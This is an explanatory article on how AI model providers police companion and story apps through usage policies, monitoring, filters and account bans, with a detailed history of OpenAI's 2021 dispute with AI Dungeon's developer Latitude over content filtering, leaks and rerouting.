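# How AI model providers have enforced their usage policies against companion and interactive-fiction apps

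## How a provider can police an app built on its model

Many chatbots and story games run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever it receives. The model often comes from a different company than the app. Companies that train language models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called model providers. They publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with the models, and customers accept them by contract. Providers have sometimes used these rules to filter, warn or cut off companion apps, whose main product is a continuing relationship with an artificial character, and interactive-fiction apps, in which a person and a model write a story together turn by turn. The best-documented cases concern the text adventure AI Dungeon, the companion app Replika, the chatbot site Project December, the character-chat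 site Janitor AI, romantic chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store and a talking teddy bear named Kumma. OpenAI was a provider in all of them.

### From provider to end user

The developer is the company or person that builds the app. The app sends text to the provider's servers and receives the model's reply through an API (application programming interface), and the developer usually pays by the amount of text. The person who types into the app is the end user, who normally has no contract with the provider. Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), the developer may build a "Customer Application" and offer it to "End Users", but is responsible for everything they do through it and agrees not to let them break OpenAI's policies. The wording of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is broader, covering the end users of products that integrate its model, Claude, as well as the developers, but the account that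 Anthropic can close is usually the developer's.

Suppose that a subscriber to a companion app built on Google's Gemini models types "I missed you today, stay up with me". The model keeps no memory between requests, so the app's software adds some stored facts about the subscriber, much of the earlier conversation, and hidden instructions that describe the character. The developer may first run a content filter, software that checks text and blocks, flags or reroutes anything it classifies as forbidden. The app then sends everything to Google under the developer's API key, the credential that identifies the developer's account.

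Google's *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in April 2026, says that automated systems scan API traffic for sexually explicit content, harassment, hate speech and dangerous material. Google keeps the prompt, the added context and the model's output for 55 days. An authorised employee may read flagged content to confirm or correct the filter's classification, and Google may manually review a project that continues to look suspicious. The rules differ for developers who buy through Google Cloud. For models outside the company's most advanced classes, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes logging only after a classifier detects suspected abuse, with storage for up to 90 days. How much of an intimate conversation Google keeps therefore depends on how the app's developer bought access to the model, which the subscriber probably doesn't know.

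Before the subscriber sees the reply, it passes back through the developer's servers, where the developer can block it, edit it or have the model generate another.

The developer knows the most about this exchange. It sees all the text and knows who the subscriber is, what they pay and how often they come back. The subscriber sees two lines of dialogue and may not know whose model wrote the second, because Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI but lets the developer leave the model and its maker unnamed. The provider sees the text and the API key. It does not ordinarily know the subscriber's name or age, and it cannot directly see the notifications, prices and reward schemes the app uses to draw people back.

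A provider can block a single reply or the developer's whole account. Blocking the account cuts off every end user of the app. Only the developer can easily block one troublesome subscriber.

### Why these apps collide with the rules

Companion and interactive-fiction apps earn money from monthly subscriptions, in-app purchases (extra messages, a better model, a new look for the character) and sometimes advertising. They are engagement-driven, meaning they earn more the longer or more often people use them. This is true even when the subscription fee is flat, because people who feel attached to a character or are halfway through a story tend to renew.

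But an app's costs can grow faster than the length of its conversations. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If every exchange adds *t* tokens and the app resends the full history each time, then *n* exchanges require *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of input. A hundred exchanges of 200 tokens contain 20,000 tokens of conversation, but the app has to send about a million. Developers shorten or summarise the history to reduce this cost, and some providers charge less for repeated text, but a devoted user on a flat subscription can still be expensive to serve. The provider charges for each message, so it earns more from long conversations and has a commercial reason to leave such apps alone.

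These apps are hard to police because of what people write in them. Users believe they are in private, write for hours, and are often either playing a part or confiding in someone. They write about sex, murder, abuse and despair. A filter that checks a single passage has little context for distinguishing a plot from a fantasy or a plan. Resending the conversation history with each message makes this worse, since an explicit scene from early in an evening's story can go through the provider's scanner again with every later message until the app drops it.

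Google announced by email that changes to its abuse monitoring would take effect on 13 December 2024. In a post on Google's forum, *Need clarification in latest email about upcoming changes to "Abuse Monitoring"* (2024), a developer asked whether choose-your-own-adventure games would have to move to another service within a month, since Google's policy ruled out graphic violence and ordinary consensual sex, both "legitimate use cases in these games". The developer also wanted a free way to check text before sending it, and complained that OpenAI had once imposed a wrongful ban, but supported this claim only with a link. A second, calmer message said Google would presumably send an email first, leaving time to tighten the safety settings. That is one person's reading, but it fits the order of steps Google now publishes.

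### The measures, from review to termination

A provider can act before an app has any users by requiring approval before launch. This spares people the loss of a character they have come to know. However, the provider's staff must review every application, and developers must wait weeks and risk building something they may not be allowed to release. The review also reveals little about what end users will later write. Little of this practice remains for ordinary apps. In its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google reserves the right to review apps whose developers choose looser safety settings. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Infobae, in *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), named model routers and AI gateways as examples. Apps that only use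 a model to run their own features are exempt.

Requiring filters shifts the work of enforcement from the provider to the developer. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes the developer responsible for safeguards against end users who try to draw out sexualised content about minors, even where the developer's own rules already forbid it. This demands little of the provider. The developer pays for the filter and has to deal with slower replies and, above all, false positives, in which an enforcement system wrongly treats permitted text or a blameless account as a violation. In a story game, each false positive interrupts a paying customer mid-scene.

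Monitoring requires computing power, storage and reviewers from the provider, and it leaves the developer's users with less confidentiality than they assume they have. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. That total includes accounts of every kind, so it can't be used to count the developers who lost access. At that volume, software has to do most of the sorting, and if 1% of the bans were mistaken, that would be 14,500 accounts. A blocked reply is less serious than a ban, and Anthropic does not treat one, on its own, as evidence of a violation.

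Warnings are the least disruptive measure for both parties. Google first emails the developer to find out what it is doing and how it might comply, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page links account restrictions to repeated violations. Anthropic recently added warnings and limits to a list that had contained only throttling, suspension and termination, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, an automated record of changes to the document. A warned developer may still lose money, since it may have to remove a feature that people pay for. Usage limits, the next step up, leave the app running but slow it down or make some messages fail at busy hours.

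A provider can suspend a developer's access to the API temporarily or terminate it permanently. If the developer has no second supplier, the characters stop answering for every user, including those who never broke a rule. By contrast, people who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, hold accounts with OpenAI, so it can act against one person. It now suspends an account for 24 hours as a warning when someone tries to generate child sexual abuse material, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

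A provider that terminates an app's access loses the developer's fees, which could be considerable for a busy companion app. The developer may lose its business and, if the provider is Google, can also lose access to the company's other services. To keep the app running, the developer has to move to a rival provider or to an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it without the maker's continuing permission. The new model may need fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples to change how a model writes, before it can reproduce the app's existing characters. These consequences give the provider leverage, the ability to change what an app does by threatening or imposing a loss of access. The provider loses that leverage once the app runs on another model, because it can no longer see the app's conversations or set its rules.

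An appeal lets the developer contest the decision. When Google contacts a developer about a suspension or closure, it includes a link to appeal. Reviewers need time to handle appeals, but an appeal helps the developer more if it is resolved quickly, because subscribers may cancel while they wait.

### OpenAI's API rules, 2020–2026

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta with a waiting list. Developers who got in could experiment, but they needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an app to the public. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) begins in February 2021 and gives an idea of how closely the company then looked at individual products. Its first entry clarifies that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements in March. The document was then called "Use case guidelines" and divided uses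 into those OpenAI almost always approved, those it considered case by case, and those it disallowed. OpenAI did not add a section on content until November 2021.

That same month OpenAI abolished the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up freely. It continued to review finished apps for almost a year after the beta ended. On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for a decision after submitting an app, provided they followed the policies. On 9 November it stopped asking them to register apps at all and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. Developers could now launch whenever they liked, but because nobody at OpenAI had approved the product beforehand, they could learn that it was unacceptable after thousands of people had come to depend on it.

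The contract gave developers little protection. Under the terms that took effect on 14 March 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), OpenAI could end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately upon notice for a material breach of the usage requirements. It could also suspend access if it suspected fraud or a use that might expose it or others to liability. Customers could not transfer API keys without consent. OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Under the general disputes clause, a customer with a grievance had to give written notice and go through up to 60 days of informal negotiation before arbitration.

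On 14 November 2023, OpenAI added a dedicated appeal route to its terms of service, allowing holders of suspended or terminated accounts to contact its support team. *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023) documents the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI had moved API customers to separate business terms that August, so the route seems to have been mainly for individual account holders. OpenAI's 2026 usage policies, which apply across its services, offer an appeal to anyone who thinks the company has enforced them wrongly.

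OpenAI has reorganized its usage policies several times. In February 2023 it merged its rules on use cases and content. In January 2024 it divided the merged rules into universal and service-specific lists. Bai (2024) noted in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* that one of these lists barred romantic companions from the GPT Store. In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a single set of policies for all its products. The revision that took effect in November 2026 again requires prior approval for model-access intermediaries and for national security and law enforcement work, but does not change the rules for companion apps.

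### The policies in force in late 2026

OpenAI's current rules date from 20 November 2026. Anthropic's are effective from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Google's are older and are in two documents: the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, and the Gemini API terms of 23 March 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving adults | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content; no rule on consensual content | Bans sexually explicit content, including "erotic chats" | Bans sexually explicit content; may make exceptions, for example on artistic grounds |
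| Minors | Bans sexualisation of minors, exposure of minors to sexual content, and underage sexual or violent roleplay | Bans sexualisation of minors, including in fiction and roleplay; extra safeguards for products that serve minors | Bans content related to child sexual abuse; no Gemini API apps aimed at, or likely to attract, under-18s |
| Companionship | No rule | No rule; chatbots must disclose that they are AI | No rule |
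| Emotional dependence, time spent | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Anthropic has the strictest policy on sex between adults. It bans depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and "erotic chats", which many companion apps sell. Google's example of prohibited sexual content is material made for pornography or sexual gratification, and its possible exceptions are more likely to cover a love scene in a serious story than an erotic companion. OpenAI's general policy does not prohibit consensual adult material. This omission predates the latest revision, since OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective from 29 October 2025, had the same wording on sexual violence and non-consensual content.

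A developer would be unwise to read that as a promise, because the model may still refuse, and getting round OpenAI's safeguards is itself a violation. OpenAI has kept erotic content restricted in ChatGPT. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the company's much-delayed "adult mode" had no launch date.

Providers' rules on minors differ in who may use an app as well as in what it may produce. Google's API terms exclude products likely to attract under-18s, so a companion app popular with teenagers breaches them even if its conversations are harmless. Since 2024 Anthropic has let developers build for minors on conditions, a change it explained in *Updating our Usage Policy*. The safeguards it suggested that year include age verification, content moderation, monitoring and educational material. OpenAI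 also permits apps for minors. It forbids the harms listed in the table and offers developers optional teen-safety policies that cover romantic roleplay, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). Its ban on underage sexual or violent roleplay already appears in a copy of its *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) presents its changes on children and teens as clarifications.

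None of the three providers has a general ban on companion apps, limits how long a person may talk to a character, or requires developers to act when someone becomes dependent on one. The closest rules concern manipulation. OpenAI forbids using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing decision-making, and products that use deception intending to cause emotional harm. Google's policy covers deception, mainly fraud, impersonation and misinformation, but has no comparable clause on manipulation.

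A provider could perhaps apply this language to a character that pleads with a lonely user not to log off. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives such a case as an example, and intent and impaired judgement are hard to establish from a log of messages. The disclosure that Anthropic requires is easier to check, and a developer can satisfy it with a line of text in the app's interface. Because none of the three companies has a specific rule on engagement, a developer that keeps out minors and explicit sex and states that its characters are artificial would break no such rule if it charged by the message and sent daily reminders in a character's voice.

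## AI Dungeon and OpenAI's content rules, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model narrates the world, as a dungeon master does in tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. The player types an action or a line of dialogue, the model writes what happens next, and the story continues for as long as the player likes. Nick Walton, who created the game, gave Utah Business the example of handing a dragon a pastry and opening a bakery with it. Many players preferred to write about sex, and in some of their stories the characters were children. OpenAI objected in the spring of 2021, and Walton's company, Latitude, responded with a filter that also caught many players who had written no such stories.

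### A game with one supplier

Walton built the first version of AI Dungeon at a college hackathon. He released the version that became popular in December 2019. It ran on GPT-2, a model OpenAI had published for anyone to use, and he gave the code away through Google Colab, a service for running demanding programs on Google's computers. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) cites Walton's figure of 100,000 players in the first week. Six weeks after its release, the game had more than a million players. Walton co-founded Latitude in Utah to turn it into a business.

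OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back while the game ran on it. That changed in July 2020, when Latitude began using GPT-3, a far more capable successor that OpenAI sold only through its API. In Latitude's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, Walton described several weeks of work with OpenAI, including comparison tests and fine-tuning on AI Dungeon data. Latitude called the resulting model Dragon and offered it to premium subscribers, so the feature people paid most for now depended on OpenAI. Walton wrote that his first version could almost never tell a cohesive story, whereas Dragon could stay coherent over hundreds of actions.

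OpenAI also benefited from AI Dungeon. It used the game in its marketing and reported on its website that the game had more than 20,000 players a day, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). It also exempted Latitude from the filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most API customers had to use. OpenAI was approving apps one at a time then, so it presumably granted the exemption knowingly.

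Sex had been part of the game from its first days. Some players complained that the model introduced it unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon to travel. Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged on Reddit that several players had sent him examples that left them deeply uncomfortable. Players also noticed in the early months that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode", which removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotica, because the model used more euphemisms. For a time in 2020, Latitude also tried a filter that replaced "rape" with "respect".

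In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that Latitude was still working out how to constrain the model. He said the company wanted to help players avoid content they disliked and did not intend to police their stories, but two months later it was scanning them.

### How the stories came to light

OpenAI and Latitude have given different accounts of what happened next. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed that players were typing words that made the game generate sexual stories involving children. OpenAI then asked Latitude to take immediate action.

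Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters*, a help page dated 2023, that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it was the one to start the conversation with OpenAI. By this account, OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit the material, and Latitude agreed with the decision.

Much of what the two companies say is compatible. Anyone browsing the game could find a published story, while OpenAI's monitoring could pick up text that a player had kept private. Latitude knew about some of this material before April, since its staff had already banned players they caught generating it. But each company says it acted first. Wired reported within weeks of the events that Latitude was working on "necessary changes" after a warning from OpenAI, which makes OpenAI's version of the final step more convincing.

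Accounts differ on whether the stories broke an existing rule. Utah Business reported that they violated OpenAI's terms of service, while Latitude says that OpenAI changed its policy in response to them. OpenAI's public guidelines had no section on content until November 2021, so OpenAI may have told Latitude about the new rule before publishing it.

### The filter of April 2021

Latitude says OpenAI gave it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's filter, which would also have blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own. It has since said that there was a real risk of OpenAI shutting it down.

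Latitude, the developer of AI Dungeon, began testing a content filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players. People in the middle of explicit stories began to see an error message that the AI didn't know what to say. The next day, Latitude explained that the test covered sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including "loli", a genre of fantasy content that sexualises childlike characters. The company promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

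Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist that applied to both what players typed and what the model wrote. A blocklist stops any text that contains a forbidden word or phrase. Latitude has called the filter simple and poorly executed, but did not explain its rules. Since the game still allowed child characters and sexual content separately, a filter aimed at the combination would have had to look for signs of both.

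The best-known false positive from AI Dungeon's filter may have come from keyword matching. TechSpot (2021) gives the sentence as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". The phrase "8-year-old" usually describes a child, and "turn on" can have a sexual meaning, so a program that searched for both would flag the sentence even though they refer to a computer. Another of TechSpot's examples fits this guess less well. The filter also flagged a question about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy", which contains no sexual term. It may have been checking earlier parts of the story as well, or it may just have been crude.

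Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported similar trouble from a player who spoke to Vice. The filter flagged this player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle immediately after a swear word. In another story the player was a mother, and the filter stopped the model from mentioning her children, so she couldn't hug them goodbye before leaving for work. Walton told Vice that these flags were mistakes and that Latitude was working on ways for players to report them.

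Players posted screenshots suggesting that the filter also missed some of the material it was meant to block. A longer word list would have caught more of it but also interrupted more innocent stories, because matching words doesn't show who is doing what to whom.

Latitude had hurried to build its own filter to avoid OpenAI's broad one, but its players ended up with OpenAI's filter anyway. By early May, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. Latitude's help page describes the two filters as alternatives and does not mention this later demand, but the new arrangement the company announced that August was meant to solve the problem of OpenAI's filter blocking players.

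### What the 31 per cent counts

Two days after the test began, a player published *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), an analysis of what people had been writing in the game. The player, a site reliability engineer who used the handle AetherDevSecOps, had found a security flaw on 18 April that let anyone read unpublished stories in bulk. The player told Latitude the next day, and Latitude fixed the flaw before the report came out. The player had found the same flaw once before, and said openly that the report was meant to put pressure on the company.

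The player had downloaded every adventure created from 15 to 18 April, about 343,000. The player then discarded multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening prompts and everything the model had written, and kept at most five adventures per user. That left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million actions that players had typed.

An adventure counted as explicit if the player's own text contained at least one word used only in a lewd sense. About 59,100 adventures, or 31.4%, met this test. Adding words that can be innocent or lewd raised the total to 87,300, or 46.3%, which the player labelled NSFW ("not safe for work").

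The 31% is therefore a share of adventures. It does not measure the share of players who wrote about sex or how much of each adventure was sexual, and it gives no information about stories involving children. The player called the figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete, and leaving out the model's replies probably lowered them further. But a single listed word was enough for an adventure to count, so a long quest with one crude joke counted the same as an adventure that was erotic throughout. Vice overstated the finding when it reported that roughly half of the game's content was porn, and the player made a similar mistake by treating almost half the adventures as almost half the users.

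Sexual writing was a large part of what people did in AI Dungeon, even allowing generously for sexual words that came up incidentally. OpenAI's general filter would have interrupted a substantial share of all games, which supports Latitude's complaint that the filter was unsuitable.

The security flaw was Latitude's own failing and unrelated to OpenAI's demands. Latitude did not make its own disclosure until nearly six months later, as Gizmodo (2021) reported. The player had obtained stories and the usernames attached to them, but no passwords or email addresses. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude says it knows of no one else who used the flaw and admits it took too long to tell people. In the same week, players learned that a stranger had been able to read their private stories and that Latitude's staff might start reading them too.

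### Human readers and automatic bans

Once the filter flagged a story, a Latitude employee could read it. Walton told Vice that a developer reviewed the "very few cases" that violated the terms of service, to check that the software was right. Latitude explained on Discord, a chat service many players used, that a reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked mistaken but might go through the user's other stories if it looked correct.

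The leaked data shows that players typed at least 3.9 million actions in four days, or close to a million a day. If the filter had wrongly stopped one action in every thousand, Latitude, which had 20 employees, would have had nearly a thousand mistakes a day to deal with.

Many players accepted that Latitude should police published stories but objected to its reading private ones. One player, who goes by Mimi and claims to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. Another, CabbieCat, told Vice that the game was an excellent therapeutic tool because players could pause or edit a scene. CabbieCat had used it to deal with their experience of childhood sexual assault. A filter looking for signs of children and sex would be especially likely to flag such a story, and a reviewer would then read private, deeply personal writing.

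Latitude later said that it had to review stories by hand to remain compliant with OpenAI. In April 2021, it had told players that the review was meant to improve the filter, enforce its own policies and comply with the law. Both explanations could be true, but the claim that OpenAI required the review relies on Latitude's own account.

The software could also ban people without a human decision. Latitude admits that the first version of its system used "algorithmic banning" and that it banned some players by mistake, including some who hadn't written the offending text. Because the app resends earlier parts of the story, a passage that the model wrote in one turn becomes part of the input in the next. If a filter checks the input without recording who wrote each part, it will attribute the model's text to the player. An anonymous reader commenting on Techdirt's study described a suspension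 that followed when a player continued from a passage the model had written. The comment is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Latitude's admission.

Part of the problem was the text Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Players found that it contained unsafe material, which could lead the model to write sexual scenes for people who hadn't asked for them. Latitude said it should have screened the data better. It removed the material and trained a new model.

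The unwanted scenes did not stop. Latitude says it later discovered that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data. It does not explain how it knew, and because OpenAI controlled the model, Latitude may have inferred this from the output. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI trained its models on billions of words from the web, and Wired noted that some of this text was unsuitable for minors. Players had also seen children appear in sexual scenes before the game moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Whatever the source of these scenes, Latitude was punishing some players for text generated by a model the two companies had prepared together.

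AI Dungeon's rating in the Google Play store had once been as high as 4.8 out of 5. Three weeks after the filter appeared, it was 2.6, according to Utah Business. The drop was partly due to players deliberately lowering the score in protest, so the rating reflects their anger better than the game's quality. Some players cancelled their subscriptions. The moderators of an unofficial Discord server effectively closed it for a while so that they could sleep.

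Others looked for a replacement. NovelAI, a new rival, planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-source model outside OpenAI's control. Its Discord server grew from zero to more than 6,000 members within days, although NovelAI did not yet have a product, even for early testing.

### The Taskup leak

According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, the company learned on 27 May 2021 that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude traced the leak to Taskup, a firm it had never used, and asked whether OpenAI knew the name.

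OpenAI investigated and found that its data-labelling vendor was using Taskup. Data labellers read samples of text and mark what they contain, so that software can learn to recognise it. OpenAI wanted the labels to improve its detection of sexual text involving children, and some of the samples came from AI Dungeon. A single Taskup contractor had posted parts of the samples. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

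A player's story had therefore passed from Latitude to OpenAI, then to OpenAI's vendor, then to Taskup, and then to a contractor who frequented 4chan. Latitude says OpenAI shared the data without its knowledge or permission. Players knew even less, because they had no contract with OpenAI and had spent the previous month arguing about whether Latitude's employees would read their stories. Ending Latitude's own review would not have affected the review done for OpenAI.

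The contractor also claimed to have information that would identify a player. Latitude does not ask for personal details beyond an email address, but it believes a player may have typed real names and places into an adventure. The information never became public. Removing usernames before sharing text would not have prevented this risk, since players write personal details into their stories.

Latitude was slow to tell players about this leak too. It blames its lawyers at the time, who wanted to finish reporting to European data-protection authorities first. It also says that OpenAI at the time had to approve all communications and took longer to do so than Latitude would have liked. If that rule was already in force in April, it may have contributed to the poor explanations players got about the filter. OpenAI's side is available only through Latitude, which by then had good reason to shift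 some of the blame to others.

Any provider that wants a filter able to distinguish a laptop from a child needs training examples that people have read and labeled. The more accurate filter that players wanted therefore depended on people reading stories like theirs. OpenAI could have asked permission, used volunteers' stories or kept the work in-house, but it would still have needed people to read them.

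### The rerouting arrangement of August 2021

In mid-August, Latitude announced that it had agreed on a new approach with OpenAI. Until then, the game had refused to continue when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter. Under the new approach, a turn worked as follows.

1. The player typed an action, and OpenAI's filter checked the request.
2. If the filter found nothing, the request went to OpenAI's model, which wrote the next part of the story.
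3. If the filter flagged the request, the game sent it to one of Latitude's own models.
4. Latitude's model continued the story, subject to Latitude's content policy but free of OpenAI's broader restrictions.

If a player's knight cut off an enemy's head, OpenAI's filter might classify the scene as forbidden violence. Before August this would have left the player stuck, but now a different model continued the fight, and the player might notice only a delay. Latitude warned that its own models would be slower.

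After this change, a false positive from OpenAI's filter slowed the reply instead of stopping the story. The filter was no more accurate and could still misjudge sword fights and love scenes. Latitude also expected fewer mistaken flags and suspensions, and it ended human review the same month.

OpenAI ensured that its own model would not write the forbidden text, which was the most reasonable thing it could ask for, but it gave up any say over the rest of the game. The same players could still get adult sex and graphic violence in the app, and from then on Latitude alone decided, under its own policy, what happened to a flagged request. Sexual content involving children was banned regardless, because Latitude had adopted that ban as its own rule.

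The arrangement may have done less for privacy. Latitude did not say whose computers ran OpenAI's filter. If OpenAI's did, the company still received the passages that its model never answered.

### How much choice Latitude had

Latitude's account implies that it had no real choice in April, and the state of the market largely supports this. AI21 Labs, an OpenAI rival, lists the first press coverage of its Jurassic-1 models under 11 August 2021. *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* called the larger one, with 178 billion parameters, the largest language model ever released for general use by developers. This is a seller's claim, but it suggests that there were few alternatives four months earlier. Latitude could have gone back to GPT-2, but it would have lost the coherence its subscribers were paying for. NovelAI's slow start indicates that building a game on the open models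 of the time took a long time, even for a company with thousands of people waiting.

The evidence that OpenAI threatened to cut the game off is weaker. Latitude describes a risk that OpenAI would shut it down, while Wired reported only a request for immediate action. Latitude relied on a single supplier, so it had reason to take the request seriously even without an explicit threat.

Latitude's lack of alternatives explains only why it had to filter the game, and quickly. The company had known for more than a year that the model could write children into sexual scenes, but it still had no solution when OpenAI intervened. It chose to test the filter without warning anyone and to let unproven software ban people. It had also failed to screen its own fine-tuning data. Latitude has since apologised for most of this and accepts responsibility for choosing its partners. If OpenAI did require human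 review in the spring, that requirement had become negotiable by August.

"Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement to Wired. He had a strong case for the prohibition itself. OpenAI sold a service that produced the text, so it was more closely involved than a company that merely stores what others write. Some of the stories were public, and Latitude itself agreed with the prohibition. Players who complained to reporters objected to the filter's errors and the loss of privacy, and few defended the banned material.

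His argument does not justify blocking everything OpenAI's filter blocked, such as a sex scene between adults or a fight with a dragon. OpenAI had tolerated both for nine months while it advertised the game. OpenAI also shared responsibility for the rush in April because it had exempted Latitude from its filters. If it had insisted on a narrow filter against sexual content involving children before GPT-3 went into the game, the two companies could have tested it on a small number of players.

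### New suppliers and the "Walls" approach

By the end of 2021, Latitude planned to depend less on OpenAI. Walton said the company would move more of its games to other models and expected to host most of them itself, according to *The creators of AI Dungeon are launching an experimental AI-powered game platform* (2021). Some would be open-source models, which still trailed OpenAI's but had improved.

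Latitude's main replacement for OpenAI was AI21. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) says that Latitude approached the company just after Jurassic-1 launched, and that OpenAI had a "policy of non-violence" that ruled out quests, swords and fights. This is a rival's sales material and surely exaggerates, since people had been using GPT-3 to play out fights with dragons since 2020, but Latitude makes a milder version of the same complaint on its own help page.

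Latitude changed suppliers partly because of OpenAI's rules, but cost also mattered. Its head of product, Ryan Seamons, told AI21 that running models was one of the company's largest continuing expenses, so Latitude might have looked for a cheaper supplier anyway. AI21 helped Latitude move from the 178-billion-parameter model to one with 17 billion, which was cheaper and faster and which the companies judged good enough for the game.

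The savings from a cheaper model let Latitude generate several replies to each action and choose the best. They also paid for a different kind of filter, "Walls", which uses a similar technique for safety and, judging by the help page, dates from 2022. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the game generates several possible replies and checks them against a boundary meant to keep the AI from writing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. If one reply fails, the player gets another. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened and suggesting ways to continue.

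This interrupts fewer games because a turn fails only if the filter rejects every reply. If the filter rejects 5% of replies and the game generates three independent ones, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one turn in 8,000. Replies to the same story resemble each other, so all three would fail more often than that, particularly when the story itself is close to breaking the rules. But if the filter occasionally misjudged a reply about a laptop, the player would usually not notice.

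Latitude changed the consequences for players more than it changed the prohibition. In private single-player games, it no longer flags, suspends or bans anyone, and it says that no human reviews the cases in which the model reaches the content boundary. However, according to Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, a player who thinks the filter has made a mistake can press a button to carry on, which sends the story anonymously for review. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says that staff read players' inputs only with permission or when players submit feedback.

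Latitude also encrypts stored stories, but the game has to decrypt parts of a story and send them to the language model for every reply, because the model can't work with encrypted text. When another company runs the model, that company receives readable text, and the player's privacy depends on Latitude's agreement with it. Latitude says it has demanded stronger data protection from its suppliers since the Taskup leak.

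### The game's suppliers and rules in 2026

OpenAI later returned to AI Dungeon as one of several model suppliers. Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* records that Latitude offered ChatGPT to subscribers and in February 2024 added GPT-4 Turbo for its two highest membership levels. By then players could also choose Dragon or the open-weight models Mixtral and MythoMax. Latitude's *What is Dragon?* explains that Dragon kept the name of the 2020 GPT-3 version but now ran on a 17-billion-parameter model from AI21. If OpenAI had withdrawn its models at that point, some subscribers would have lost a model they preferred, but the game would have continued with the others.

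As of June 2026, Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* names current models from the Mistral, Llama, DeepSeek, GLM and Gemma families, all of them open-weight, and none from OpenAI. Latitude has fine-tuned several of them for the game with an outside collaborator. One of these, Equinox, is a version of Google's Gemma 4 with "reduced refusals", meaning that it less often declines to continue a story. Three "Dynamic" options switch between models at random. One uses only DeepSeek models, but Latitude does not disclose which models the other two, Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large, use, so either could include an OpenAI model.

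Latitude still depends partly on suppliers, even though it uses open-weight models. Latitude tells players that it sometimes drops a model because the provider has retired it, so other companies evidently still run some of its models. But another company can host the same open-weight model, whereas nobody could have hosted GPT-3 in 2021 without OpenAI's consent.

According to Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences*, the company chooses the models for Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large partly by "player engagement and retention metrics". It also charges for memory. With DeepSeek V3.2, subscribers on the lowest level listed get room for about 4,000 tokens of story, while those on the highest get 128,000. OpenAI's known demands in 2021 concerned the content of the stories, and nothing in either company's account suggests that OpenAI objected to features that encouraged people to play longer.

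AI Dungeon's rules are now looser than those OpenAI's filter imposed. Latitude's *Community Guidelines*, in a copy from April 2026, sorts published stories and scenarios into Everyone, Teen, Mature and Unrated, and allows explicit sex between consenting adults in the Unrated category. The guidelines do not apply to private stories, where the only remaining restriction is on the sexual exploitation of children. Players can set their own limits on what the AI writes, and the default is "Safe".

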